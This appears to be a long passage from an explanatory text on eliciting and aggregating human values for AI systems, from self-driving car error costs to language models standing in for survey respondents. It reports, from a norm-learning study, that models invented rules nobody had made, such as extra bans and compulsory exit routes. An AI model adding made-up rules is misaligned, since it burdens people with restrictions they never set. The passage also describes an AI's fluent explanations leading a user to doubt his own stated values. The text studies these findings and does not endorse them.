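Developers don't have to decide in advance which groups matter. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that finds groups from people's choices. It is meant for systems that act in a series of steps, such as a car finding its way through a town. The algorithm learns how well each behaviour serves each value, and how much weight each group gives to those values. With two values, a group's score for a behaviour is

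score = w₁ × (how well it serves value 1) + w₂ × (how well it serves value 2)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Suppose a fast route scores 0.9 for reaching the destination and 0.4 for pedestrians' safety, while a slow route scores 0.5 and 0.8. A group with weights of 0.7 for arriving and 0.3 for safety gives the fast route 0.75 and the slow one 0.59. A group with the weights reversed gives them 0.55 and 0.71, so it prefers the slow route.

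People compare pairs of behaviours, saying which one serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the groups. It then repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict her choices, and adjusts the weights and value scores to fit those choices better. As the system learns new behaviours, people compare those too.

With enough groups, everyone could have their own, which would combine nothing. The algorithm therefore balances two quantities. *Representativeness* is the average share of comparisons on which a person and her group agree. *Conciseness* is the share on which the two most similar groups disagree, and it is low if two groups are nearly the same. The algorithm looks for groups that minimise

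(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

In a firefighting simulation, 15 artificial agents shared five sets of weights, and the algorithm found four or five groups with a representativeness of 0.968. In a driving simulation, 28 agents shared 14 sets of weights, and the algorithm found between four and six groups with a representativeness of 0.908. No people took part in either test, although the researchers had tried an earlier version, which handled single decisions, on real data.

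An average of 0.908 could hide someone whom the groups represent badly. If 27 agents agreed with their groups 93% of the time and one agreed only 30% of the time, the average would be about the same. Six groups can't represent fourteen sets of weights exactly, and they are likely to represent a person with rare views least accurately.

The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention medicine as a field where this holds. The PRISM answers about truthfulness suggest that it doesn't hold for chatbots, as does the apple game used by Blair and colleagues, in which nearly everyone had a different idea of respect. The algorithm would treat someone with an unusual idea of safety as misjudging which route is safe. Even after the algorithm has found the groups, someone still has to choose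 the weights for a car that everyone encounters.

#### Discussion before a vote

People could also discuss the matter before they vote. Suppose the person who said 100 learns that sudden braking injures people in the cars behind, and lowers her answer to 30. The geometric mean of the three answers falls from 12.6 to 8.4, which raises the threshold from 7.4% to 10.6%. The median stays at 10, so her change of mind has no effect under that method.

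Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale want future surveys to tell people about trade-offs, such as the one in a study they cite, where training a language model to be warmer made it less accurate. People who ask for both qualities would presumably like to know this. The European Commission's expert group on automated vehicles also combined public participation and AI literacy in one recommendation, according to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020).

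These are proposals, and neither source tested whether discussion brings people closer together. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't expect information to settle every dispute, and they regard the one over chatbots' safety restrictions as moral because people differ about how much risk of harm is acceptable. Discussion also takes an evening or a weekend, which shuts out many shift workers and parents of small children, and confident speakers can sway the other participants. But discussion gives the minority a chance to persuade others, which averaging can't do.

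### Passengers, pedestrians and buyers

Any of these methods can go wrong if developers ask the wrong people. A car company can reach its customers most easily, but pedestrians bear most of the risk of a miss and may never buy a car. In the survey by Chan and colleagues, the ratio was about 10 from the passenger perspective and 30 from the external one. The passengers' answers alone give a threshold of about 9%. Weighting both groups equally with a geometric mean gives a ratio of about 17 and a threshold of 5.5%. Young children also face the risk, but someone else would have to answer for them.

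Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, and their answers to questions about self-driving cars depend on which role the question brings to mind. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed about 1,900 Americans in six online studies on cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more people.

| Question | Result |
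|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% yes |
| Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% yes |
| How likely are you to buy a car that always protects its passengers? (1–100) | median 50 |
| How likely are you to buy one that would sacrifice you and a relative to save more people? (1–100) | median 19 |

In another of the studies, participants divided 100 points among different programs for cars. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car the participants might buy themselves.

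Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People think everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet they would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. If both kinds were on sale, few would choose the self-sacrificing one. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, as some do with vaccinations for schoolchildren. But average support for legally enforcing self-sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten people. The median rating for how likely people were to consider buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

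They conclude from this that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might increase deaths overall. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and that the law would prevent another 20. If the law also put off half of the buyers, it would lead to about 500 deaths a year while preventing at most 20. These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on whether people would do what they said. The participants earned 25 cents each for answering questions about a product they couldn't buy in 2015, and the scenarios left no doubt about who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects public feeling at the beginning of a new issue and may not last.

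The dilemma still matters for how developers word their questions. "What should cars do?" and "Which car would you buy?" can lead to opposite settings, even if the same people answer both. A company that learned only from its sales would learn to protect passengers, and could truthfully claim that it had followed its users' preferences. Developers would do better to ask people for a rule that applies to every car, including their own. That doesn't remove self-interest, as the low support for a law shows, but it makes people consider those outside the car as well as its passengers.

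### From what people value to what is right

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that survey answers don't show what the car ought to do, even if developers ask the right people, in the right words, and combine the answers by a method that everybody accepts. A survey can establish that most people think a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but it doesn't follow that the car ought to treat a miss as 10 times as bad. Philosophers call this kind of inference, from what is the case to what ought to be, the naturalistic fallacy.

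Adding a premise such as "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values" can make an argument of this form valid. Kim and colleagues find this premise unacceptable. Research shows that most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery and thought it right. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to talk from Twitter users in 2016, soon repeated their racist and misogynistic posts. Developers can keep bad examples out of the training data, but then the machine's ethics come from the principles they used to choose the examples. Kim and colleagues think this approach is reasonable, provided that developers state and defend those principles.

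Kim and colleagues apply the argument to a model that other researchers had fitted to Moral Machine answers. Using the model to summarize what people in a region prefer involves no fallacy. But if people there place less value on members of an ethnic minority, a car that follows the summary will also give those members' lives less weight. The Moral Machine's designers could reply that their scenarios don't mention ethnicity. Kim and colleagues answer that leaving it out is itself an ethical choice. The resulting picture of the culture is inaccurate because it omits a widespread prejudice, and it still isn't ethically sound because nobody has examined the preferences that remain.

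Saying that combining preferences maximises utility does not justify combining them. Utilitarian ethics uses "utility" to mean something good in itself, such as happiness, but in a fitted model it is only a number that is higher for the options people choose, and people may choose out of prejudice.

One reply comes from democratic theory. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adopt the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that aligning AI is a political problem rather than a metaphysical one, so the process for choosing its principles should be fair and democratic. On this view, a survey is meant to choose a ratio fairly, not to discover the correct one. People disagree, but one ratio will apply to all of them, and a fair procedure gives the result authority much as an election gives authority to a government whose policies may be mistaken. This avoids the fallacy because it starts from a claim about what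 ought to be, namely that people should have a fair say in rules that bind them.

The appeal to fair procedure is a strong reply, but most surveys don't meet the standard it sets. An online questionnaire answered mainly by young volunteers isn't equivalent to an election, even if it collects millions of responses. Democracies also don't let majorities make some decisions, and appealing to fair procedure isn't enough to identify which ones.

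Another reply is that developers have no value-free setting. If they reject the public's ratio as mere opinion, they must still use the equal-cost rule or some other ratio. Kim and colleagues' remark about ethnicity supports this reply, since leaving a question out is an ethical choice in cars as well as in surveys. But this shows only that the software will reflect somebody's values, and engineers could still say that those values should come from experts.

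Kim and colleagues give reasons to doubt that experts would settle the question. Ethicists notoriously disagree, and studies suggest that their intuitions aren't very different from other people's. Kim and colleagues instead start from principles that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as respect for autonomy, and use observation to find out whether an action meets them. For example, if a principle forbids exposing people to risks they haven't accepted, developers need a survey to learn which risks people accept. Public opinion still has a role, but a smaller one. This approach works best when a principle forbids something outright. It is less clear how the principle of autonomy would help anyone choose between a ratio of 10 and one of 30. For such choices, a fair procedure for combining answers may be the best developers can do.

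### Legal limits on public preferences

A government can rule out some preferences, however many people hold them. The German Ethics Commission, whose rules Chan and colleagues consulted, proposed such a limit in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, one of the commission's rules forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

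This clashes with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, where the four characters people spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Awad and colleagues don't conclude that governments should follow this preference, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a self-driving car kills children in such a situation. A limit is still useful, because people in the same data also tended to spare executives over homeless people.

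Other German rules fit public opinion better. Visitors to the Moral Machine agreed, for example, with the rule that human life comes before animal life. The commission also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. Passengers therefore couldn't vote to protect themselves at the expense of bystanders, even if there were more passengers than bystanders. Awad and colleagues doubt that this rule would work well in other countries, because people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally.

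The commission's rules were recommendations without legal force. Germany amended its road traffic law in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles, and the amendment appears to include a similar ban on weighing human lives by personal characteristics. Anyone designing a car for German roads should consult the current statute, along with the law of every other country where the car will be sold.

It is unclear how such a ban applies to a cost matrix. Suppose developers add a class for children and, because the public asked for it, set the cost of missing a child at twice the cost of missing an adult. The car will then brake for a 3% chance of a child but not for a 3% chance of an adult. On an empty road, this protects children without harming anyone else, and the European expert group's view that cars may take extra care around vulnerable people seems to support it. But if the car has to choose between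 a lane with a possible child and a lane with a possible adult, the same costs could steer it towards the adult. The developers would have made that choice, which the commission's rule forbids, when they set the costs.

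## Using AI models in place of human respondents

Many AI models now accept pictures as well as text. A developer can give such a model a photograph and a written dress code and ask whether the outfit breaks the code. The model outputs a verdict, so the developer doesn't have to infer one from factual labels or hire labellers. If the dress code changes, the developer can update it in the prompt.

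Developers might want such a model to apply a written rule, to predict what most people would say where there is no written rule, or to reproduce the spread of people's views, for example that 55% would object to an outfit and 45% wouldn't. A model may do one of these well and another badly.

### Verdicts on pictures

*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced NormLens, one of the earlier datasets for testing whether models can judge behaviour from a picture. The researchers paired pictures with actions, such as a picture of a driver's seat with "reading a book", and asked five people whether each action was acceptable. The five disagreed about half the time, across roughly 2,000 cases.

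Models do well when the norm is familiar and the story is clear. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being on time, and offering a seat to an elderly person. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote six short stories about each norm and turned each story into a four-panel comic strip. The models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone scolded the offender.

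GPT-4o answered 98.75% of the questions correctly from the text and 92.5% from the comics, making 3 mistakes in 240 answers from the text and 18 in 240 from the comics. All five models together averaged 95.33% from the text and 83.58% from the comics. The models had the most trouble with stories in which someone punishes bystanders for failing to punish an offender. Newer models might do better.

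These scores are less impressive than they look. Six of the eight questions were yes-or-no, and the stories were set up so that "no" was correct 69% of the time. A program that identified the norm and the person it applied to, then answered "no" to everything else, would have scored 77%. The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 76.66% on the comics. Two of the researchers decided the correct answers. Two outside readers each checked the stories for one norm and agreed with nearly all of those answers. The study therefore shows that models can follow a simple story about a rule everyone knows, but it doesn't show how they handle cases that people dispute.

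*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) uses less familiar norms and pairs of pictures that differ in one relevant detail. In one pair, a guest at a Japanese celebration gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning. Given the country where the picture is set, the model classifies the behaviour as culturally significant, offensive or neutral. It gets credit only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly.

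The researchers took norms from three existing text collections and made most of the pictures with image generators. They recruited 212 people from the 16 countries concerned and had three of them judge each pair. Of 8,456 candidate pairs, 3,272 passed the checks, which included majority agreement on the labels. The researchers also gave the models written descriptions of the pictures, to find out whether the models were failing to see the detail or failing to understand it.

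| Pairs classified correctly | Picture only | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Average of the 12 leading models | 18.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |

Guessing would give 11%. Models did better when the picture came with a description, so poor vision explains some of the failures. They did better still with the description alone, which suggests that they have trouble connecting what they see with what they know about a culture. But even then, the best model got more than half of the pairs wrong, so Yerukola and colleagues conclude that judging the behaviour is the hardest part.

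The models were weakest at detecting violations. On a combined measure of precision and recall, three leading models scored between 14 and 54 out of 100 for offensive behaviour, compared with between 58 and 67 for significant behaviour. For a developer who only wants to detect violations, the scores for offensive behaviour matter more than the low totals, because about 64% of the pairs contrast significant behaviour with neutral behaviour, and a model can fail those without accusing anyone of a violation.

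Training on 64,000 artificial pictures with explanations raised one small model's score from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's. The gains were largest in southern Asia, south-eastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, though the model got worse on pictures set in Argentina. Developers can therefore teach a model some of what it lacks, but this one still fails on about seven pairs in ten, so it isn't ready to replace local labellers.

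### Rules that nobody has written down

A robot in a care home would have to learn unwritten customs, such as where residents queue for snacks. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn such rules by watching. Gillian Hadfield worked on both this study and the dress-code experiment.

In the simulation, a model controls a newcomer to a café, where the other customers are simple programs. The café has one of 50 hidden rules, such as "everyone must leave through the left door". The rules are arbitrary, so a model can't know them from training. Whenever someone breaks the rule, a red X marks them for one step. After 200 steps, the model keeps its final statement of the rule and has to complete new errands without breaking the rule.

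Claude Opus 5 did this in 55.3% of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so it could apply most rules and failed mainly at working them out. People reached 88%, but that figure uses the best human performance on each rule, so it shows only that the tasks were solvable.

The models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from other customers' permitted behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that customers mustn't move near members of another group. It kept this rule while 173 such moves went unpunished, and revised it only after its own move brought a penalty.

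Models also invented rules. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final statements, 43% were spurious, neither contained in the real norm nor implied by it. In one case it correctly described how to queue, then added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. The exact share is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, judged which rules were spurious. Still, a developer who asks a model to infer a school's dress code from past punishments may get the real ban on short skirts along with several bans the school never made. She would have to check every rule, since one correct rule doesn't show that the others are correct.

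### Average preferences and contested cases

For moral questions without a written rule, researchers can compare models with people's recorded answers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 configurations of language models between 5,000 and 10,000 dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. For each model, Takemoto calculated how strongly the nine factors, such as age, affected its choices, and compared these nine numbers with the worldwide human averages:

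D = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's number − human number)²)

A smaller D means closer agreement. D shrank as models grew, roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of adjustable numbers in the model. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human averages, since 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation between models, though Takemoto used estimated sizes for the commercial ones. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models.

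A model could match the worldwide average of human answers exactly without matching any single country, so closeness to that average shows little about disagreement. Takemoto notes that the human answers came mainly from Western countries.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured disagreement case by case. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with an average of 32 verdicts each. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers then calculated

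gap = |share of people who find the behaviour acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|

The average gap between the models' split of verdicts and people's was 25 percentage points for the best single models and 22 when the researchers pooled answers from several models. The gap was small on dilemmas where people nearly all agreed, but where people were almost evenly split, it rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pooled answers. It rose because models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, and choosing at random would have come closer to the human split on those dilemmas.

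Part of the gap may arise because people judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to keep models from recalling the forum's answers. A check with human readers found that the rewriting preserved the main facts, so it probably doesn't explain a gap of 30 points. The models' reasons also relied more heavily on a few values. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values.

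### A majority that looks unanimous

A test that counts only majority verdicts can miss this problem. Suppose 100 people judge four outfits against a dress code, and a model judges each outfit 100 times.

| Outfit | People who find a violation | Model's answers that find one | Same majority? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 98% | yes | 43 points |
| B | 60% | 99% | yes | 39 points |
| C | 95% | 100% | yes | 5 points |
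| D | 10% | 1% | yes | 9 points |

The model matches the majority on every outfit, so its accuracy is 100%. But its answers differ from the human answers by 24 points on average, and for outfit A, 45 people saw no violation, compared with 2 in the model's answers. If the school punishes a wearer only when two thirds of people find a violation, it would punish only the wearer of C based on the human answers, but the wearers of A, B and C based on the model's.

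Research on simulated survey answers has found similar narrowing. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) attributes it to alignment training, the later stage that fits a model's replies to people's preferences. The best model in that study, after further training on survey data, kept only half of the spread of human answers. But in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), removing safety training made one model's answers more varied and another's less varied, so alignment training can't be the only cause. In that study, the narrowing was severe for questions of personal judgement, the kind used to elicit values.

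Telling a model to answer as a woman of 60 or a man of 20 doesn't reliably restore the variety. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* that models tended to keep the same viewpoint when the described person changed. In the study by Russo and colleagues, persona prompts did no better than the best ordinary prompts.

An easier remedy is to ask the model for percentages: "Of 100 people in this town, how many would say that this outfit breaks the code?" *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that earlier research found such estimates match human opinion better than the probabilities a model assigns to its own possible answers, which concentrate on one or two options. Models' estimates therefore seem to contain information about disagreement that is missing from their own answers.

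Russo and colleagues tried a more elaborate fix. They used the reasons people had given to work out how often people mention each value when discussing a given topic, then gave the model a different, randomly drawn set of values each time it judged a dilemma. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on contested dilemmas from 31 to 5. The 5-point gap is surprisingly low, since with 32 answers per dilemma, even random draws from the correct split would miss it by about 7 points on average. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, which is probably a better guide to what developers could expect. But the method needs a large collection of human reasons to start from.

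Developers who test such repairs need to check more than averages. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, compared models with shoppers in an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodles. Some models matched the average number of packets people bought, but none reproduced the spread of purchases better than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions and always gave the overall human distribution. Asking models to reason first made the match worse, although reasoning had brought models closer to people's average preferences in Takemoto's study. The choice of measure also matters. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), the same answers looked close to human ones on one measure and far from them on another, which penalised models more for choosing rare options too often.

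### Whether to substitute

The most obvious argument for using models is that they cost less. Russo and colleagues spent about $1,257 on experiments in which ten models each gave some 52,000 verdicts, or roughly a quarter of a cent per verdict. Human verdicts in the dress-code experiment cost about five cents each. At that price, a forum that receives a million comments a day would spend a million dollars a day to get twenty human verdicts on each, so without models, comments would often realistically get no verdict.

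Another argument for using models is that they can cover places and subjects for which developers can't easily find respondents. But the models in the *NormViz* tests did worst on several of the regions that AI training data tends to neglect, so better coverage may still require people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* describes an earlier study in which models reproduced individuals' survey answers 85% as accurately as those individuals did two weeks later, but the researchers had first interviewed each person for two hours.

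Consistency is an advantage when a model applies a written rule such as a dress code, since two people in the same outfit should get the same verdict. It is less of an advantage when developers want to know what people think. A person may change her answer because the case is close, and developers would miss this if they relied on a model that gives the same answer 98 times in 100.

The strongest practical argument against substitution is that minority views disappear, as those of the 45 people did in the example. Training can then make the loss permanent. If developers use the model's judgments as labels, the next model learns that outfit A is a clear violation, and testing it on such labels would hide the mistake, just as testing on factual labels does. The first model learned from people's writing and ratings, but by this stage no human answers are left to correct the mistake.

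Even a perfect prediction of people's answers wouldn't give them a say, just as an accurate election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. Some defenders of surveys argue that a public setting gets its authority from a fair procedure, and if so, people must actually have had a say in it. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which itself develops a method for generating survey answers, warns that synthetic answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

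This objection has less force when the alternative is a default that nobody chose either. A small company with no budget for a survey might do better to set its camera software by a model's estimate of public opinion than to treat all mistakes as equally bad. But none of these studies asked models how serious it is to mistake a person for road, so they don't show how good such an estimate would be. Surveying a few hundred people for a single cost matrix would also cost much less than labeling millions of pictures, so the survey is a poor place to save money.

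### Dividing the work between models and people

For large labelling jobs, such as checking 10,000 photographs against a dress code, developers could let a model handle the clear cases and ask people about the rest. But models are often confident about contested cases, so developers can't rely on that confidence alone to decide which cases to send to people.

1. **Try the model on a small human sample.** Twenty people judge each of 200 randomly chosen photographs. The developer compares the split on each photograph, not just the majority, and checks whether the model does worse for some groups or settings.
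2. **Sort the remaining photographs.** Several different models estimate what share of people would find a violation. A photograph counts as contested if any estimate lies between 20% and 80%, or if the models disagree about the majority. Say this applies to 1,800 of the 9,800.
3. **Ask people about the contested ones.** Twenty people judge each of the 1,800, and the developer keeps all their answers, including the minority's.
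4. **Audit the apparently clear ones.** Twenty people also judge 400 photographs drawn at random from the other 8,000, without seeing the model's verdict. A random draw matters because the developer is looking for mistakes that the models gave no sign of.
5. **Act on the audit.** If people turn out to be divided on 20 of the 400, or 5%, then about 400 of the 8,000 are probably contested too, with a plausible range of roughly 250 to 600. The developer can widen the limits in step 2, send more photographs to people, and audit again.

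People would judge 2,400 photographs in the first round. At five cents a verdict, this would cost $2,400, compared with $10,000 for all 10,000 photographs. The saving rightly shrinks if the audit goes badly.

The auditors need to include people affected by the verdicts, because a small group may object to verdicts that the majority finds obvious. In a school where 5% of pupils wear religious dress, a random panel of 20 people would include none of them about a third of the time. An audit by such panels could find near-unanimous agreement on how to judge a photograph, even though those pupils would disagree.

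## Testing the trained system and correcting it in use

People's answers can have effects they didn't intend. In the survey by Chan and colleagues, higher ratings for missed pedestrians led to more missed pedestrians. Developers therefore have to test what a system does once it incorporates those answers.

### Agreement with new verdicts

Developers first need people who didn't supply the training answers to judge pictures the network hasn't processed before. For a dress-code model, they can compare its output with these people's decisions. A car's software needs two checks, because it can be wrong about where pedestrians are or about how to weigh missed pedestrians against false alarms. Labellers mark the pedestrians in the test photographs so that developers can check the software's detections. Other people then compare the results of two settings, one of which might find 30 more pedestrians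 but raise 270 more false alarms, and say which they would want.

Counting mismatches treats them all alike. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) instead gives each example its own cost and counts only the excess over the best possible answer. Suppose 11 of 20 people say that one outfit breaks the dress code, 19 of 20 say that another does, and the model says neither does. On the first outfit, the model contradicts 11 people and the best answer would contradict 9, so the excess is 2. On the second, it contradicts 19 and the best answer would contradict 1, so the excess is 18 and the error counts nine times as much. In experiments on pictures, text and tables, models had significantly lower error on this kind of measure than on a plain count, so their mistakes were mostly on the less costly examples. But developers still have to justify deriving costs from disagreement,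 because the one person in 20 who disagrees may be the person wearing the outfit.

### Errors by type and by affected group

Reporting a cyclist as a vehicle and reporting one as road both count as missing a person, but the car will probably still brake in the first case. Developers therefore need a full table comparing what the software reported with what was there. They can multiply each count by its confusion cost and add up the results. If the total isn't lower than under the equal-cost rule, something has gone wrong, most likely with the network's probabilities.

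Software that treats mistakes as equally serious for everyone can still protect some people less. Suppose the network gives a half-hidden adult a 20% chance of being a person, but gives an equally hidden child only 8%. With a threshold of 10%, it reports the adult and overlooks the child, although nobody said that children matter less. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that detectors overlook children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that face detection software also tends to miss darker-skinned people more often, but that studies disagree about whether women or men are at a disadvantage.

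Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on photographs of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors tended to miss people more often if they stood side-on, had their legs parallel or kept their arms straight. The side-on result is the most worrying, because people crossing in front of a car usually appear in profile.

Developers can test how well the network detects children or wheelchair users even if it has no separate classes for them, because only the test photographs need the extra labels. They can't divide false alarms into the same groups, because there was no pedestrian to label. But false alarms affect passengers and the drivers behind, so developers can group them by how sharply the car braked and how closely other vehicles were following.

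### Consequences on the road

How often missed detections would hurt someone depends on how many occur in a row, not only on the total count. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres a second. If its camera takes ten pictures a second and the software misses a pedestrian in three consecutive pictures, the car travels about 4 metres in that time. If the software misses her in twenty consecutive pictures, the car travels 28 metres, more than half of the 46.5 metres that Chan and colleagues took as the braking distance. Twenty isolated misses would give the same count but do far less harm.

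Developers have to test a self-driving car's camera software together with the other sensors and the path planner, in simulation or on a closed track. They should choose the scenes people care most about, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, and include some where caution is dangerous, such as when the car brakes for a shadow with a motorcyclist close behind. They should count collisions, near misses and hard stops.

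### Small changes in the elicited values

A survey can only estimate how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Different respondents, or the same respondents on another day, would have produced a somewhat different ratio, so developers need to know whether the difference matters. Suppose the plausible range for this ratio, r, is 5 to 20. The probability threshold for reporting a detection is 1/(1 + r), which is 16.7% when r is 5 and 4.8% when r is 20. The software will drop a detection with a 10% probability of being real if r is 5, but report it if r is 20.

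One such detection proves little, so developers should count how many patches in the test images have probabilities between the two thresholds. If there are 300, with an average probability of 10%, and the network is well calibrated, about 30 of them show people.

| | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Report a person above | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| Result for the 300 patches | 30 people missed | 270 false alarms |
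| Harm if a miss is 5 times as bad | 150 | 270 |
| Harm if a miss is 20 times as bad | 600 | 270 |

Each setting does less harm by its own standard, so more testing of the software can't show which is right. The developers have to ask people again, with a better question or a larger sample. If only 3 patches lay between the thresholds, they could use either ratio and spend the money on something else.

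*Strength Is Not Value* (2026), a paper on finding errors in data tables, ran a simple version of this test. It fixed the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and tried seven penalties for a miss, from 0.1 to 10. The losses changed in size, but the main conclusion about its ranking methods held at every ratio.

With more than two classes, the cost matrix has too many entries to vary one by one, a difficulty that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also notes. Developers could instead take a few hundred random samples of their survey respondents, with replacement, build a cost matrix from each sample, and see how much the reports change. This keeps each person's answers together, which matters because someone who rates one mistake as serious often rates the others as serious too.

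Some detectors are also much more sensitive than others to the confidence cutoff. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept every detection, however low its confidence score, the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians. It missed 34% when they dropped detections scoring below 0.25, and 61% when the cutoff was 0.75. For another detector, Cascade R-CNN, the figures were 1%, 6% and 11%. These scores aren't necessarily calibrated probabilities, but developers using ALFNet would need a more exact answer from the public than those using Cascade R-CNN.

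### Why approval can't replace the tests

Asking users whether the system reflects their values would take far fewer resources but, like acceptance research, would overlook any misses that passengers don't notice. Users can report only *perceived alignment* (how far they believe a system acts on their values), not *actual alignment* (how far it does).

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people judge an AI system's picture of their values. They recruited 20 people, with an average age of 23, through personal and professional networks. For about a month, participants chatted with Day, a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to behave like a good friend, without mentioning values. Each participant sent it 159 messages on average. Participants also completed a standard survey with 57 questions about 19 values, and then judged three things in a long interview.

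- **Extraction:** a map of the topics that software had picked out of their chats as important to them.
- **Embodiment:** four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, such as what the wealthy owe to society. The AI based one answer on the person's chats, one on their survey scores, one on random values and one on views opposite to theirs.
- **Explanation:** the AI's attempt to fill in the value survey on their behalf, with a reason for every rating.

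Participants rated the AI's answers from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"). Answers based on their chats scored 77, those based on the survey 73, those based on random values 51, and those expressing the opposite views 35. The score for random values suggests that a vague, friendly answer sounds a bit like almost anyone. When the AI filled in the value survey, 63.6% of its ratings were within one point of the person's own on the six-point scale, though two ratings chosen at random would be that close 44% of the time. Still, 13 of the 20 participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

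The explanations helped convince users, sometimes more than they should have. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI rated it 2, taking the subject's absence from his chats as evidence that he didn't care, and explained that he didn't really think about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said, and seemed to accept the lower rating. The fluent explanation had led him to doubt his own answer. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgement.

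One woman changed her mind for a good reason, because the AI's explanations made her realise she had misread some of the questions. No group saw the ratings without the explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations changed people's answers, or how often the change was for the worse. We know the man changed his mind only because he had filled in the survey first. If the researchers had just asked him at the end whether the AI understood him, his answer would have looked like evidence of alignment.

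Yun and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should ask for the user's view before giving its own, show reasons for and against its conclusion, and link to the messages it relied on. These are sensible ideas, but the study didn't test whether they reduce over-reliance.

### A scale for perceived alignment

Researchers have mostly written their own questions about perceived alignment, which makes studies hard to compare. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a common questionnaire in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They collected 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires and kept 106 after removing duplicates and consulting seven experts. They recruited 673 people in the United States and Britain, and 601 completed the survey. Each person saw one of six scenarios, including a self-driving car, a travel adviser, and a care robot that enforced health goals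 set by its purchaser against the will of the person it looked after.

The researchers discarded careless responses, analysed the remaining 518, and found two groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. The final version has 13 statements. Eight measure *value understanding*, with items such as "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes." Five measure *value manifestation*, whether the system's actions fit what the user wanted, with items such as "[This system/agent] led me away from what I wanted", which are scored in reverse. The overall score is the average of the two parts.

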